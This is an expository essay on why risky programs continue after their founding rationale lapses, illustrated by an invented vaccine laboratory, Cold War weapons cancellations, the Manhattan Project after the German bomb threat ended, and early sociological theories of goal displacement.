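# How organizations keep risky programs going after their founding rationale disappears

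## What it means for a program's founding reason to disappear

Governments and companies sometimes start programs that put outsiders at risk, such as weapons laboratories, experimental reactors and, more recently, the training of very capable AI systems. They usually give a reason for accepting the danger, such as that an enemy is building the same weapon, a fuel is about to run short, or somebody less careful will get there first. When that reason disappears while the work is still going on, some programs close, and others continue with the same staff and buildings but a different justification. Sociologists, psychologists and historians have been trying to explain why programs continue in this way for more than a century.

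An invented case shows the parts. Suppose a government believes that a hostile neighbor has turned a livestock virus into a weapon that also infects people. It founds a laboratory at the edge of a town to develop a vaccine. The laboratory will cost $3 billion over ten years, and its engineers put the chance that live virus escapes at 1 in 1,000 for each year of work. The *founding rationale* of a program is the reason its founders gave, when it began, for accepting its costs and risks. Here it fits in a sentence: the country needs a vaccine because the neighbor has the weapon. To check it, someone has to break it into *premises*, the factual claims that the rationale depends on and that could turn out false:

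1. The neighbor has the weapon, or soon will.
2. The laboratory can produce a working vaccine in about ten years.
3. Nobody else will produce one sooner, and no existing drug does the job.
4. The chance of an escape stays near 1 in 1,000 a year.

A *stop condition* is an observable event that the organization has said in advance would lead it to end or pause the program. The founders might announce on opening day that they will stop working with live virus if inspectors establish that the neighbor has no weapon, if no candidate vaccine protects animals by the end of year six, or once enough vaccine is in storage, regardless of who made it.

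*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at the RAND research institute for the US Army. Planners list the claims about the future on which a plan rests, and mark as important those whose failure would force a change of plan. Dewar and colleagues observe that few organizations have such a list, so planners must usually reconstruct it from documents and interviews. Planners then attach "signposts" to the vulnerable assumptions, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. Signposts only prompt planners to reconsider, so they are probably easier to agree on than stop conditions, which bind planners in advance. RAND, introducing a later book on the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traced many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

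### Four kinds of lapse

A founding rationale *lapses* when people in the program could know that a premise is false, or that the goal has been met or is out of reach. Suppose a program was founded to counter a neighbor's weapon, and in year six an inspectors' report shows that the weapon never existed. The premise was false from the start, but the rationale lapses only when the report arrives, because until then the staff were mistaken and had no reason to stop. It lapses then even if the director leaves the report unopened, because the director could have read it.

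A program's founding reason can disappear because the threat it was meant to address has ended or was never real. It can also disappear because the program succeeds. For example, once a laboratory has developed a working vaccine and stockpiled enough of it, several hundred specialists may have no requested work left to do.

A program can lose its founding reason because its goal proves to be out of reach. Between 1946 and 1961, the United States tried to build a military aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. GAO, the congressional audit office, put the cost at about $1.04 billion. The program ran turbojet engines on nuclear heat on the ground, but it produced no prototype aircraft and no nuclear-powered flight. In March 1961, President Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that a first experimental flight would take at least another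 $1 billion. He ended the development work.

In the fourth kind of lapse, someone else or another machine has met the goal. Kennedy's message also cut back the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. The country still wanted to be able to strike back after a nuclear attack, but missiles would do that far more cheaply, better survive an attack on their bases, and be in place before the B-70 was available in large numbers.

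People inside a program can dispute some of these lapses more easily than others. It is hard to deny that freezers are full, but when a goal is out of reach, people can nearly always argue for one more year. The nuclear aircraft program went on for fifteen years. Nobody can show that a program has missed its goal if the goal isn't fixed. GAO found that officials had kept changing the aircraft program's objectives, from research to an accelerated weapon system and back, and as late as 1959 a congressional committee complained that the program had no firm objectives.

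### When carrying on is reasonable

A lapse does not oblige anyone to stop. Suppose the inspectors clear the neighbor at the end of year six, when the laboratory has spent $2 billion, and the director proposes to finish the vaccine anyway because the virus also breaks out naturally on farms. This new reason is a *replacement rationale*, one that people offer for continuing after the founding reason has lapsed. Suppose protection against farm outbreaks is worth $1.5 billion, too little to have justified founding a $3 billion laboratory.

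But $2 billion of the $3 billion is already spent and can't be recovered. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to leave such sunk costs out of the comparison. The relevant costs are the remaining $1 billion and the remaining risk. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that the virus escapes over four more years is about 0.4 percent. If an escape would do $50 billion of harm, the expected loss is $200 million. Finishing therefore costs $1.2 billion and returns $1.5 billion, so the director is right.

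Under the same guidance, officials must count what the assets could earn in their next best use. If a hospital would pay $400 million for the building now but will have built elsewhere by year ten, finishing the vaccine means giving up that money, which turns a $300 million gain into a $100 million loss. Officials must also calculate "switching values", the points at which changing one key assumption would reverse the conclusion. Without the hospital's offer, the vaccine stops being worth finishing once the yearly chance of an escape exceeds 1 in 400, which would make a decent new stop condition.

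Some philosophers think the rule against counting sunk costs is too strict. The economics blog post *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) relays Thomas Kelly's argument that if others have made great sacrifices for a valuable end, one may reasonably want those sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that finishing the work can redeem them. This seems right for a dead colleague's unfinished book, but it is a poor argument to give the townspeople, who would bear four more years of risk to honor somebody else's effort.

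In *Drucker on Planned Abandonment*, a posthumous adaptation of his books, the management writer Peter Drucker (2018) proposes that organizations regularly ask of every activity whether they would start it today, "knowing what we now know", if they were not already doing it. If the answer is no, he says, they must not commission another study. Answering Drucker's question literally would mean counting the laboratory's $2 billion as if it had to be spent again. Under a fairer test, a replacement rationale is sound if it would have justified starting the program at today's remaining cost and risk, and if someone with authority openly asked whether it would. "Openly" means that the people deciding admit that the old reason has gone and treat stopping as a real option.

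The Pentagon came close to this in June 1969 over the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a planned series of small space stations from which two-man crews would photograph Soviet and Chinese weapons. When President Johnson approved it in 1965, only a crew seemed able to work the camera. By 1969 automatic operation looked practical. In the Department of the Air Force's *MOL Decision* (1969) papers, John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, compared what each option would still cost:

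| Option | Remaining development cost | Cost of each launch |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with crews | $1,295 million | $130–140 million |
| Put the camera on an uncrewed satellite | $845–1,045 million | $67–73 million |
| End everything | $97 million | none |

Foster mentioned the roughly $1.3 billion the department had already spent but left it out of the comparison. He agreed that a crew would improve the average resolving power of the photographs by 10 to 20 percent and take several times as many photographs of urgent targets, but judged that an uncrewed system could do "the essential job". The defense secretary made the same recommendation to the President in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *MOL*. NASA dates the cancellation to June 10, 1969.

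The public was never told MOL's founding rationale. The draft press release described the program as an attempt to learn what military men could do in space. In a classified draft letter to the chairmen of congressional committees, the defense secretary was to explain that its primary purpose had always been photography, and to ask them not to probe the so-called experiments too deeply. Officials with authority thus weighed the program on its merits, but the public could not have noticed if its founding rationale had lapsed.

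### Drift, and a law that forces the question

*Rationale drift* is a change in a program's stated reasons while its main activity continues, without an open decision on whether the new reasons justify the risk. At the vaccine laboratory, for example, the director's annual report for year seven might mention farm outbreaks alongside the neighbor's weapon. The next year's report might list the outbreaks first, and by year nine it might not mention the weapon, while the budget stays the same. Nobody has lied, and the farm vaccine may be well worth having, but no one with authority has weighed its benefits against the risk of working with live virus for the program's remaining years. Drift is narrower than what sociologists call goal succession, in which an organization that has reached or outlived its old goal adopts a new one, perhaps by open vote. Drift can occur with or without goal displacement,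 in which means such as budgets or survival become ends.

The US Congress has written something like a stop condition into law for one kind of premise, the cost estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) explains that, under the 1982 act, a major weapons program is in "critical breach" when its cost rises 25 percent above the current estimate or 50 percent above the original one. The Pentagon must then certify in writing that the program is essential to national security, or end it. Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2006. Before that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by resetting the estimate. Resetting the baseline hides rationale drift in the same way. If each year's report is the baseline for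 the next, no single change looks large, and only a comparison with the original text shows how far the program has moved.

A mandatory review can still fail to test whether a program is needed. The Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, went into critical breach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act's cost limits in January 2024. Janes, the defense publisher, reported an expected cost of $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. After a 120-day review, the responsible official certified that the missile was essential and that no acceptable alternative existed, and the program continued. That may have been the correct decision, but *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, calls the procedure a "box-checking exercise" that lets the defense secretary assure Congress that any given program is essential. Only cost growth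 triggers the review, so a program whose enemy had disappeared would never face one as long as it stayed on budget.

### What changes when outsiders bear the risk

The director of the vaccine laboratory is risking other people's lives, whereas an owner who finishes a hopeless hotel out of pride loses their own money. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for combinations of these roles that raise ethical problems. Under the founding rationale, the townspeople were exposed but could also benefit, since the neighbor's weapon could have reached them too. Under the farm rationale, most of the benefit goes to farmers elsewhere and to staff who keep their jobs, while the town bears the same 1 in 1,000 risk. Losing the founding rationale can therefore make a risk unfair even when the total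 benefit still exceeds the total harm, and the sum worked out above does not measure that unfairness.

The town cannot claim a right to face no risk at all from others. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that such a right would have entirely implausible consequences in technological societies. But whether an imposed risk is permissible must depend in good part on the reason for imposing it, and the reason the government gave the town no longer holds. That is a reason to ask again whether the risk is permissible, and to include the town in the discussion.

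The laboratory's six years without an escape are weak evidence that the risk is as low as 1 in 1,000 a year, because such a record would be nearly as likely if the risk were ten times higher. The official calculation of costs also omits most harm abroad. UK government guidance requires departments to count costs to households and businesses as well as their own, but with few exceptions only for UK residents. If a virus spread to other countries, much of the harm would therefore not be counted.

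### Difficulties in reading real cases

Speaking of *the* founding rationale is a simplification, because a program's backers may each have a different reason for supporting it. In a biodefense program, the minister may want a defense against a weapon, the virologists a chance to study the virus, the mayor jobs, and the public protection. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in legal disputes settle on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it, and he counts this as a source of social stability. In a risky program the same stability is a drawback, because the coalition holds when one backer's reason disappears and the others' remain. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behavior, contrasts official goals, which are general enough to offend nobody, with operative goals, which specify where the money will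 come from. An official goal such as "national security" can hardly lapse, so vague language also helps the coalition hold.

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, gave an unusually frank account of such a coalition in May 2003, when American forces in Iraq had not found the weapons that the government had gone to war over. In a Pentagon transcript that CNN (2003) aired, he said that for bureaucratic reasons "we settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on", weapons of mass destruction, although there had always been two other concerns, support for terrorism and the treatment of the Iraqi people. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003) quotes him as saying, "We've always had all three of those reasons." He may well have been right about what officials had thought, and he could cite a prewar speech that,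 he said, contained all three. But the other two might not have persuaded the people who agreed to the war because of the weapons, and for those people the weapons were the founding rationale.

Famous cases also mislead because most of them are programs that continued. A program that outlives its reason by thirty years attracts historians, while one that closes on time may leave only a line in a budget message. In his message of March 1961, besides ending the nuclear aircraft, Kennedy retired the Snark, a slow cruise missile that ballistic missiles had made obsolete, and dropped the last two planned squadrons of Titan missiles. He also cancelled the Eagle, a missile for a naval aircraft that had already lost its own funding. The previous budget had kept funding the Eagle in the hope that some other aircraft could carry it, but this replacement rationale was checked and no such use was in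 prospect. Studying only the programs still running would suggest that losing a rationale never ends a program, so estimating how often it does requires counting the closures too.

Closures are hard to count because few are complete. Kennedy moved the nuclear aircraft's materials and reactor research to the Atomic Energy Commission, which later told GAO that much of its work on space reactors was based on the technology. He kept a few B-70 prototypes, in a reduced program that cost $1.3 billion in all, partly to preserve the option of a bomber, and openly told Congress so. When the Pentagon cancelled its space stations in 1969, it planned to keep developing the camera in secret.

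## 1939 to 1945: the atomic bomb project after the German threat ended

The Manhattan Project was the American and British program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and the project's own intelligence team had good evidence of this about nine months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. But documents show that the project's leaders had a second reason almost from the start, so the case is a less clear example of a program outliving its reason than it seems.

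### The German bomb, and the other reason

In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that an atomic bomb had become possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, helped draft the letter. In its official account of the decision to use the bomb, the U.S. Army (1957) says the program that followed had the single purpose of making a bomb, if possible one that aircraft could carry, before the Germans could.

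The American government moved slowly for the first two years. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts all American spending on fission research from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million, an amount the Army spent in six days of 1944. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists it would tie up. British work changed their minds. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees who especially feared a Nazi bomb, calculated that a bomb needed much less enriched uranium than physicists had believed, which put it within reach of both the United States and Germany. Their calculation was too optimistic, and according to Wellerstein the Germans' estimates were better.

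In a memo of March 1942, quoted by Arjun Makhijani (1995) in *"Always" the target?*, Bush gave Roosevelt two reasons for the project: successful use of the bomb "might be determining in the war effort", and it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy got there first. The second reason assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb and might succeed, while the first required only that the war still be going on when the bomb was ready. Bush had already used the first argument in July 1941, before the United States entered the war, as Bernstein (1975) notes in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*. Officials therefore already had another rationale when the premise about Germany failed.

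The fear of a German bomb was sincere but already mistaken when Roosevelt approved an all-out effort in 1942. Early that year, German Army Ordnance had judged a bomb feasible but declined to attempt one, because it would cost too much and take too long in a war that Germany expected to win soon. Nobody in Washington knew this, so the rationale had not yet lapsed. Wellerstein warns against inferring the founding rationale from later statements. He writes that officials sometimes played up the continuity with the research of 1939 because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than the later stages of the project.

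### What the intelligence mission found

In late 1943 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved a small team of scientists and soldiers to follow the Allied armies and learn how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. The mission, code-named Alsos, reported to General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), a separate mission was necessary because secrecy kept military intelligence officers from learning anything about atomic energy, so they could not have judged what they found.

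The first reports were reassuring, but the evidence was weak. Two Italian physicists guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the German physicists who had used his laboratory had made little progress. Many on the Allied side did not fully trust him.

Better evidence came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had placed several leading scientists on the university's faculty. The Alsos team arrived as soon as Allied troops entered the city in November 1944, according to HistoryNet. The captured scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific side, found their papers. Big Think reports that he saw from them that the Germans had not worked out how to refine fissile uranium-235. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says he concluded that the Germans had no bomb and would probably not get one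 soon.

Preston (2017) argues that the Allies did not know there was no German atomic threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, and Groves's letter to Marshall gives this view some support. In the spring of 1945, Groves's men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. Groves wrote that while the enemy still had the ore "we could not be sure", and that its capture seemed to rule out a German bomb "definitely". A cautious official could therefore have kept the project going through the winter on the founding rationale alone, since papers from one university might not have revealed a secret program elsewhere. That rationale ended on May 8, 1945, at the latest, when Germany surrendered. The United States first tested an atomic bomb ten weeks later and bombed Hiroshima three weeks after that.

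Groves headed the mission's parent organization, so he was in a position to hear the news first. At least one physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, also heard it before the end of 1944. It does not seem to have changed many minds there. Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, told Makhijani in 1995 that until Germany surrendered, he and his colleagues had thought it was the first target.

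Alsos took on a new goal within months. By the time its teams entered Germany in February 1945, they were also trying to keep German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands. American troops could not be first to reach one plant in the planned Soviet zone, so Groves asked Marshall to have it destroyed. On March 15, 612 bombers dropped nearly 2,000 tons of explosives on it. In April, an American force cut across in front of the advancing French army to reach the laboratories around Hechingen. Alsos had 114 members when the war in Europe ended, several times as many as at its founding, but it closed that October.

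### Money and people after Strasbourg

By the time Goudsmit read the papers, the project's budget was shrinking, but its demand for skilled workers was about to rise. The spending figures below come from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, as reproduced in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The information on deferments, which kept workers in their jobs and out of the armed forces, comes from a personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army engineering district that ran the project.

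| Month | Spending | New draft deferments approved |
|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | $111.4 million | 463 |
| November 1944 | $81.8 million | 331 |
| January 1945 | $68.3 million | 1,807 |
| March 1945 | $60.2 million | 4,869 |
| May 1945 | $69.1 million | 3,343 |
| July 1945 | $47.2 million | 3,264 |

Employment on the project peaked in June 1944, at 125,310 people, and spending peaked in August. Both then fell because construction crews had finished most of the giant plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the bomb's fuel. The peaks came before the news from Strasbourg about Germany, and the monthly figures show no apparent response to it. From December 1944 through July 1945, the project spent another $485 million, or 28 percent of its total spending through July.

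OSTI's *Los Alamos*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office, describes constant growth of personnel and facilities at the weapon design laboratory by 1944, as it moved from research to large-scale development and testing. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, a very small share of the project's workforce. On November 27, 1944, a new order from the War Manpower Commission completed the rules that gave the Manhattan District undisputed first call on workers across the country. The order probably came in the same month as the findings at Strasbourg by coincidence. Late in 1944 the District also needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers for one of its projects. It sent out teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent, who could take men from other urgent war work over their employers' protests. The teams found all 190 within a month.

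Draft deferments rose more than tenfold after November, but part of the rise may reflect a stricter draft instead of a larger staff, because the draft rules changed in February 1945. Together, the figures show that the project was past its building phase and was putting more effort into finishing.

### Leaders and scientists had different targets in mind

On May 5, 1943, the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, met to discuss where to use the first bomb. Groves, Bush, Conant and two other officers attended. According to Groves's summary, quoted by Makhijani, most favored a concentration of the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbor in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. Others answered that the bomb should be dropped where, if it failed to explode, it would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. The committee chose the Japanese as the target because they were less "apt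 to secure knowledge from" the bomb than the Germans were.

The committee's discussion is contemporary evidence, but it shows less than it first appears to. Makhijani calls it a blue-sky exercise, since the project was at an early stage and nobody could predict where the Japanese fleet would be. The committee's reason for choosing Japan also shows that it still feared German science. In August 1943 it warned that in a long war the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" of German atomic bombs. Its members could race Germany to build the bomb and plan to drop it on Japan without contradicting themselves. The difference between these aims mattered more to scientists who had joined to deter Hitler, because a bomb meant only to deter a German one would have no use if Germany had none.

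Later in 1943 Captain William Parsons, the head of the project's ordnance group, chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The government's official historians inferred that Japan was already the target, because the Air Force never intended to use the B-29 in Europe. Makhijani adds that the British Lancaster could have carried the bomb in Europe, since some Lancasters carried 22,000-pound bombs, and that the B-29's main technical advantage was its range, which the Pacific required. The inference is reasonable but indirect. National pride also played a part, since General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, insisted in March 1944 that an American aircraft carry the bomb. By September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had explicitly agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese, and their summary did not mention using it on Germany.

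In a memo on April 23, 1945, Groves told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." The memo is good evidence of what Groves wanted Stimson to believe that spring, but weaker evidence of what anyone had expected in 1942. Germany was two weeks from surrender, so it was convenient to say that Japan had always been the target.

The evidence about what the scientists thought comes mostly from their recollections fifty years later. Bethe was "amazed" when Makhijani told him about the 1943 meeting, although an official history had mentioned it in 1962. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, also remembered thinking in 1944 that Germany would be the target. In hindsight, these men may have preferred to believe that the bomb was meant for Germany, but several people gave the same account independently.

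Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, recalls in *Rotblat Account* a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies against Germany. Rotblat published this some forty years later and admitted that he might not have the exact words, though the substance is plausible. Bernstein shows from wartime papers that by late 1942 Roosevelt saw the bomb as very useful for shaping the postwar world, and that he never shared the secret with the Soviet Union. But Bernstein concludes that ending the war quickly was the main purpose and impressing the Soviets a secondary one.

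### Why the scientists stayed

Rotblat asked why colleagues who had come because of Germany did not leave when that reason disappeared. The most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and after the test they would join the debate about using the bomb. Others put off that debate until the war ended, because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

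The first two groups postponed the moral question, the first until the bomb existed and the second until it had been dropped. Rotblat's account of the majority is an impression, not a count. He had to stop discussing the subject once he announced that he was leaving, so his list draws on earlier conversations and on much later ones, when everyone knew the outcome.

Richard Feynman seems to have needed no new reason to keep working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that he refused when the physicist Robert Wilson tried to recruit him at Princeton. He went back to his thesis for about three minutes, then began to pace and think about Hitler getting the bomb first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was calculating. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said his failing was to forget why he had started, so when Germany was defeated it never occurred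 to him to reconsider. If his memory is right, he was absorbed in the problem, and nobody asked him whether the work still served his reason for joining.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave his explanation much sooner. In a speech to its scientists on November 2, 1945, republished by the laboratory as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he listed the motives people had given. They had feared an enemy bomb and thought the war might be unwinnable without their own, but these concerns "wore off a little" once victory was clear. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others argued that the world ought to know what was possible, or that the United States was the safest place to develop such a weapon. Oppenheimer believed all of these and thought he had said them all himself at some time, but he said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity" and that "if you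 are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

That explanation does not depend on anything that events could prove false, so a motive of this kind cannot lapse. It also claims too much, since Rotblat was a scientist and he stopped. The speech is better evidence of how the work felt to the people who finished it than of whether they could have stopped. Oppenheimer himself had warned that people's accounts of their motives may not be adequate.

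Most of the workforce never had to decide whether to continue after the German threat ended, because they didn't know that threat was the reason for the project. The Nuclear Museum notes in *Spotlight* that only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for. A job applicant at Oak Ridge who asked what he would be working on was told only that it was secret. Even the scientists who knew about the bomb heard little about its intended use, because Groves compartmentalized information. He had good reasons to fear spies, but his rules also kept news about Germany and Japan from people who might have acted on it.

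### Two billion dollars and a fear of questions

The prospect of a congressional investigation gave officials in Washington a motive to continue that few scientists shared. The project had taken enormous resources from other war work, at times using more top-priority ratings than all other programs combined, and Congress did not know what it was for. In 1944 Senator Harry Truman tried to investigate. When the War Department refused, he wrote to Stimson that any waste would be the department's responsibility. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, reported that success would prevent an investigation, and that if the project failed "they won't investigate anything else". Groves published that quotation in his 1962 memoir, so it may be embellished.

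On March 3, 1945, James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memo that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. He proposed that scientists from outside the project review it, since even eminent scientists might continue rather than admit failure. Historians often cite the memo as a sign of pressure to finish and use the bomb, although its proposal was more cautious than that suggests. The review would have been close to an open decision about whether to continue, but it would have covered whether the bomb would work and left out whether it was still needed.

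By the summer of 1945, Truman was president and Byrnes was his representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on using the bomb. According to a biographer whom Makhijani cites, Byrnes wanted the bomb used quickly to "show results". Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for treating earlier spending as a reason to spend more, and later experiments have tested it. In this case there was also pressure to use the bomb, because an unused bomb would have been almost as hard to explain to Congress as one that failed.

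### Those who objected

When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and his colleagues did not hear the argument for leaving from the only man who had acted on it.

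The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos in late 1944 or early 1945 to discuss what the bomb would mean for civilization. The accounts of the meeting are later recollections. According to them, Oppenheimer attended and argued for continuing the work so that the world would know about the weapon when it designed the peace. Wilson stayed on the project, and decades later he regretted that he had not considered leaving when Germany fell.

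The organized dissent came from the project's Chicago laboratory and concerned how to use the bomb. In a report that reached Stimson's office on June 11, 1945, James Franck and his colleagues argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for a later agreement to ban such weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first. Szilard organized a petition to the president, and by the Army's count, sixty-four Chicago scientists signed it. In a poll of more than 150 scientists there, about two thirds wanted a preliminary demonstration, on a military objective or an empty site, and the rest split between all-out use and no use.

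By then the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, reviewed the scientists' proposals and reported on June 16 that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation".

Men like Szilard pressed for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945. Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks their views stayed the same while the project gradually changed from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

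### Was the war with Japan reason enough?

The case for continuing is strong even if the money already spent is ignored. The project had spent about $1.2 billion by the end of November 1944, and finishing took another $485 million up to the end of July 1945. The whole war cost the United States about $300 billion, or somewhat over $200 million a day, so finishing the bomb cost little more than two days of fighting. If the bomb had a one-in-three chance of ending the war a week early, it would have been worth finishing for the money alone.

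The lives at stake mattered far more. The Army planned to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu on November 1, 1945, and the main island of Honshu five months later. Japanese troops had inflicted heavy casualties even when their position was hopeless, and their government showed no sign that it would surrender unconditionally. Stimson believed that the shock of the bomb would save many times as many lives, Japanese as well as American, as it took. Bush had argued in 1941 and 1942 that the bomb might decide the war, so a defender can fairly say that the Pacific rationale was not an excuse made up after the German threat ended.

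Critics reply that invasion and the bomb were not the only choices. Many officers believed that blockade and bombing would force a surrender with far fewer deaths than an invasion. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, later wrote that he had seen no justification for invading "an already thoroughly defeated Japan". But General Douglas MacArthur thought the air war on Germany had shown that relying on bombing was unproven. Makhijani points out that Japanese diplomats were quietly looking for a face-saving way to surrender. Some historians argue that the bombings were meant more to intimidate the Soviet Union than to end the war. Bernstein disagrees about which aim mattered more, but he argues that the hope of influencing the Soviets discouraged American leaders from looking hard for alternatives.

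Part of the disagreement concerns two separate decisions. The decision in the winter of 1944 to finish the bomb is easier to defend than the decision to drop it on a city in August 1945, because a government with a finished bomb could still have demonstrated it, threatened to use it or stored it. The sum above also counts only American money, leaving out the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the arms race that Franck's group and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr were already predicting.

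Nobody with authority seems to have weighed the Pacific rationale against stopping the project. Stimson's last talk about the bomb with Roosevelt, in March 1945, dealt mainly with its effects, and his first full briefing of Truman, in April, dealt mainly with its political and diplomatic consequences. He later said that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard a responsible official suggest that the country should not use the bomb. The military's strategic planners could not compare it with blockade or invasion, because only a handful of senior officials knew it existed. Bernstein writes that Truman inherited the assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon and was poorly placed, politically and psychologically, to question it. The project's rationale therefore changed without an open decision, though the new rationale might have been strong enough to justify continuing if officials had considered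 the question openly.

Japan's surrender removed the project's other reason, the war in the Pacific, and this time the project shrank. More than 10,000 people left in September 1945, and by November monthly spending had fallen to $23.9 million. Wellerstein attributes the decline to postwar uncertainty and an indecisive Congress. In his November speech, Oppenheimer suggested that nations agree, as an interim measure, to make no bombs. Employment on the project was rising again by late 1946, shortly before a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the plants and laboratories.

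## 1911 to 1966: sociologists explain why organizations outlive their goals

Rotblat and Oppenheimer pointed to scientists' motives to explain why people had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Since 1911, sociologists had been developing a different explanation, that an organization gives people reasons to continue, whatever first drew them to it. They studied ordinary organizations such as a socialist party, a temperance union and a polio charity. They developed the ideas of goal displacement, in which means become ends, and goal succession, in which a new goal replaces the old one.

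### Michels: leaders who need the party

The German sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties, which stood for equality and revolution, were so cautious and so firmly controlled by a few officials. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party to reach a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907 (Jacobin, *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, 2024).

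Michels's argument in *Oligarchy* begins with size. Ten thousand members cannot meet often enough to run an organization, so they elect delegates. At first they control the delegates tightly. Early Italian farm workers' leagues, for example, let nobody negotiate with employers without written authority signed by every member. But the work becomes complicated, and members cannot easily replace a delegate who has mastered public finance or committee procedure. Unpaid leaders become paid professionals who stay in office.

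Michels's theory about power also becomes a theory about goals once officials depend on the party for a living. The party opened a school for future officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labor movement or got a job there directly after the course. The other 40 went back to manual labor, and Michels observed that such students tended to resent it. Officials who had escaped factory work through the party had a lot to lose if a failed uprising destroyed the party. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Michels thought these leaders had the best intentions but came to put the party's survival ahead of anything its members wanted.

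Max Weber, Michels's mentor, read the book before publication and sent him objections in December 1910. One objection was that a party's leaders may be more revolutionary than its members. Drochon adds that the German party's shift from revolution toward better living conditions matched what ordinary members wanted. If so, its cautious leaders departed from the official program but still represented their members. Michels's experience came from Marburg, a university town where many members were craftsmen and printers who deferred to educated men like him. The party's goal also had not lapsed, since the revolution had neither happened nor become clearly impossible.

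### Merton and Selznick: rules and allies

Robert Merton's explanation focused on clerks rather than leaders. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that a large office needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with promotions and pensions. After enough years, the staff value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases the rule-makers never imagined. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years, even though he had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

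Merton called this the displacement of goals, and other sociologists later also applied the phrase to Michels's party officials. Merton's essay relies on anecdotes and reasoning and reports no fieldwork. It could explain why a laboratory keeps up its test schedule after the tests have lost their purpose, but not why anyone would look for a new purpose.

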